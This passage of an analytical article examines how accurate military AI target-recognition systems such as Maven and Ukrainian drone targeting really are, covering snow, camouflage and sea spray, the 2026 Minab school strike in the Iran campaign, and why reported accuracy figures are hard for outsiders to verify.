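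The public benchmarks don't include a comparable test in snow. Snow can hide the lower hull and edges of the vehicle and changes its contrast with the ground. The effect depends on the sensor, because dry snow is nearly transparent to X-band radar but hides details from a visible-light camera. York mentions "various types of imaging data" but doesn't give a separate score for each, so it is unclear from the 30% figure which classifiers have trouble with snow.

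The scores in Ukraine improved after the team collected more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores of 10% to 30% "started to come back up", but gave no final figure. If "detection score" means average precision, a score of 30% is not the share of tanks the software found.

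Pictures of a column on a road are also a narrow training set. A network could learn to recognize tanks partly by the road and the vehicles in front and behind, and then miss a single tank at the edge of a wood. Testing the network on tanks in other places would show whether this happened.

### Developers' claims and newer systems

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He said it works well in large offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged. The figure is a developer's estimate, not a published test result. He has little commercial reason to understate what his own drones can do, so a low figure from him is somewhat more believable than a high one would be.

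Matviyuk's explanation fits the loss one would expect from nets and branches, a loss the public benchmarks don't measure. But "capture" could mean detecting a vehicle, identifying it or keeping the drone locked on to it. A drone may classify a tank correctly and then lose it behind smoke a second later.

Public accounts of newer American systems contain judgments instead of percentages. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says automatic target recognition on US drones "has not been successful". The project had collected a large set of images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. That demonstration does not establish how often the algorithms succeed.

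The drones had other problems besides poor recognition. Manson says that the algorithms arrived late, were hard to fit onto different drones, and met resistance from manufacturers who preferred their own. She told Hendrix that sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship. In that case, cleaning the lens or adding a second camera might help more than a better classifier.

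### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System not only found objects in images but also combined many kinds of intelligence, helped commanders choose targets and suggested weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the US campaign against Iran. An error rate of 1% would mean about 130 wrong strikes, but the article gives no error rate for the campaign or for the image classifiers within Maven.

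On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Published accounts suggest that the cause was outdated records, not a classifier error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019. The note was stored in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility.

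AI may still have contributed to the Iran school strike in another way. A Bloomberg investigation found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some military staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that identifying such problems was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report.

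Counting the strike as a classification error would therefore confuse misclassification with outdated information. A classifier can correctly label every object in a seven-year-old photograph and still leave a commander with the wrong idea of what is at the site today. Better accuracy under changed conditions would not have connected the analyst's note to the database.

### Why outsiders can't check the figures

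Accuracy measured in a war can be overstated because someone has to confirm what each object was, and vehicles that nobody notices are left out of the count. The MSTAR testers, by contrast, knew the serial number of every vehicle. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and 40 are hidden so well that neither the software nor the analysts find them. If the software correctly identifies 36 of the other 60, evaluators would report 60% accuracy, although it identified only 36% of all the tanks. The reports on Maven don't describe how evaluators established the right answers, so the size of this error is unknown.

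There are also fewer independent sources than articles. Manson's interviews and the review of her book all rely on her reporting. She wrote a Bloomberg magazine article on Maven before the book, so the 2024 Bloomberg figures may share some of her sources. Agreement among these accounts mainly shows that she has told the story consistently.

Shanahan presented the rise to 80% as an achievement of a new project, and Simpson used the 25% to warn about poor training data. Neither official was trying to describe typical performance, so both figures may be accurate and still be unusual.

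Benchmarks rarely change several conditions at once, as happened in Ukraine, where the terrain, weather and vehicles all differed from those in the training data. But no published figures show how accurate the same algorithms were under each change alone, so the field reports can't show whether the combined loss was larger or smaller than expected from the separate losses.
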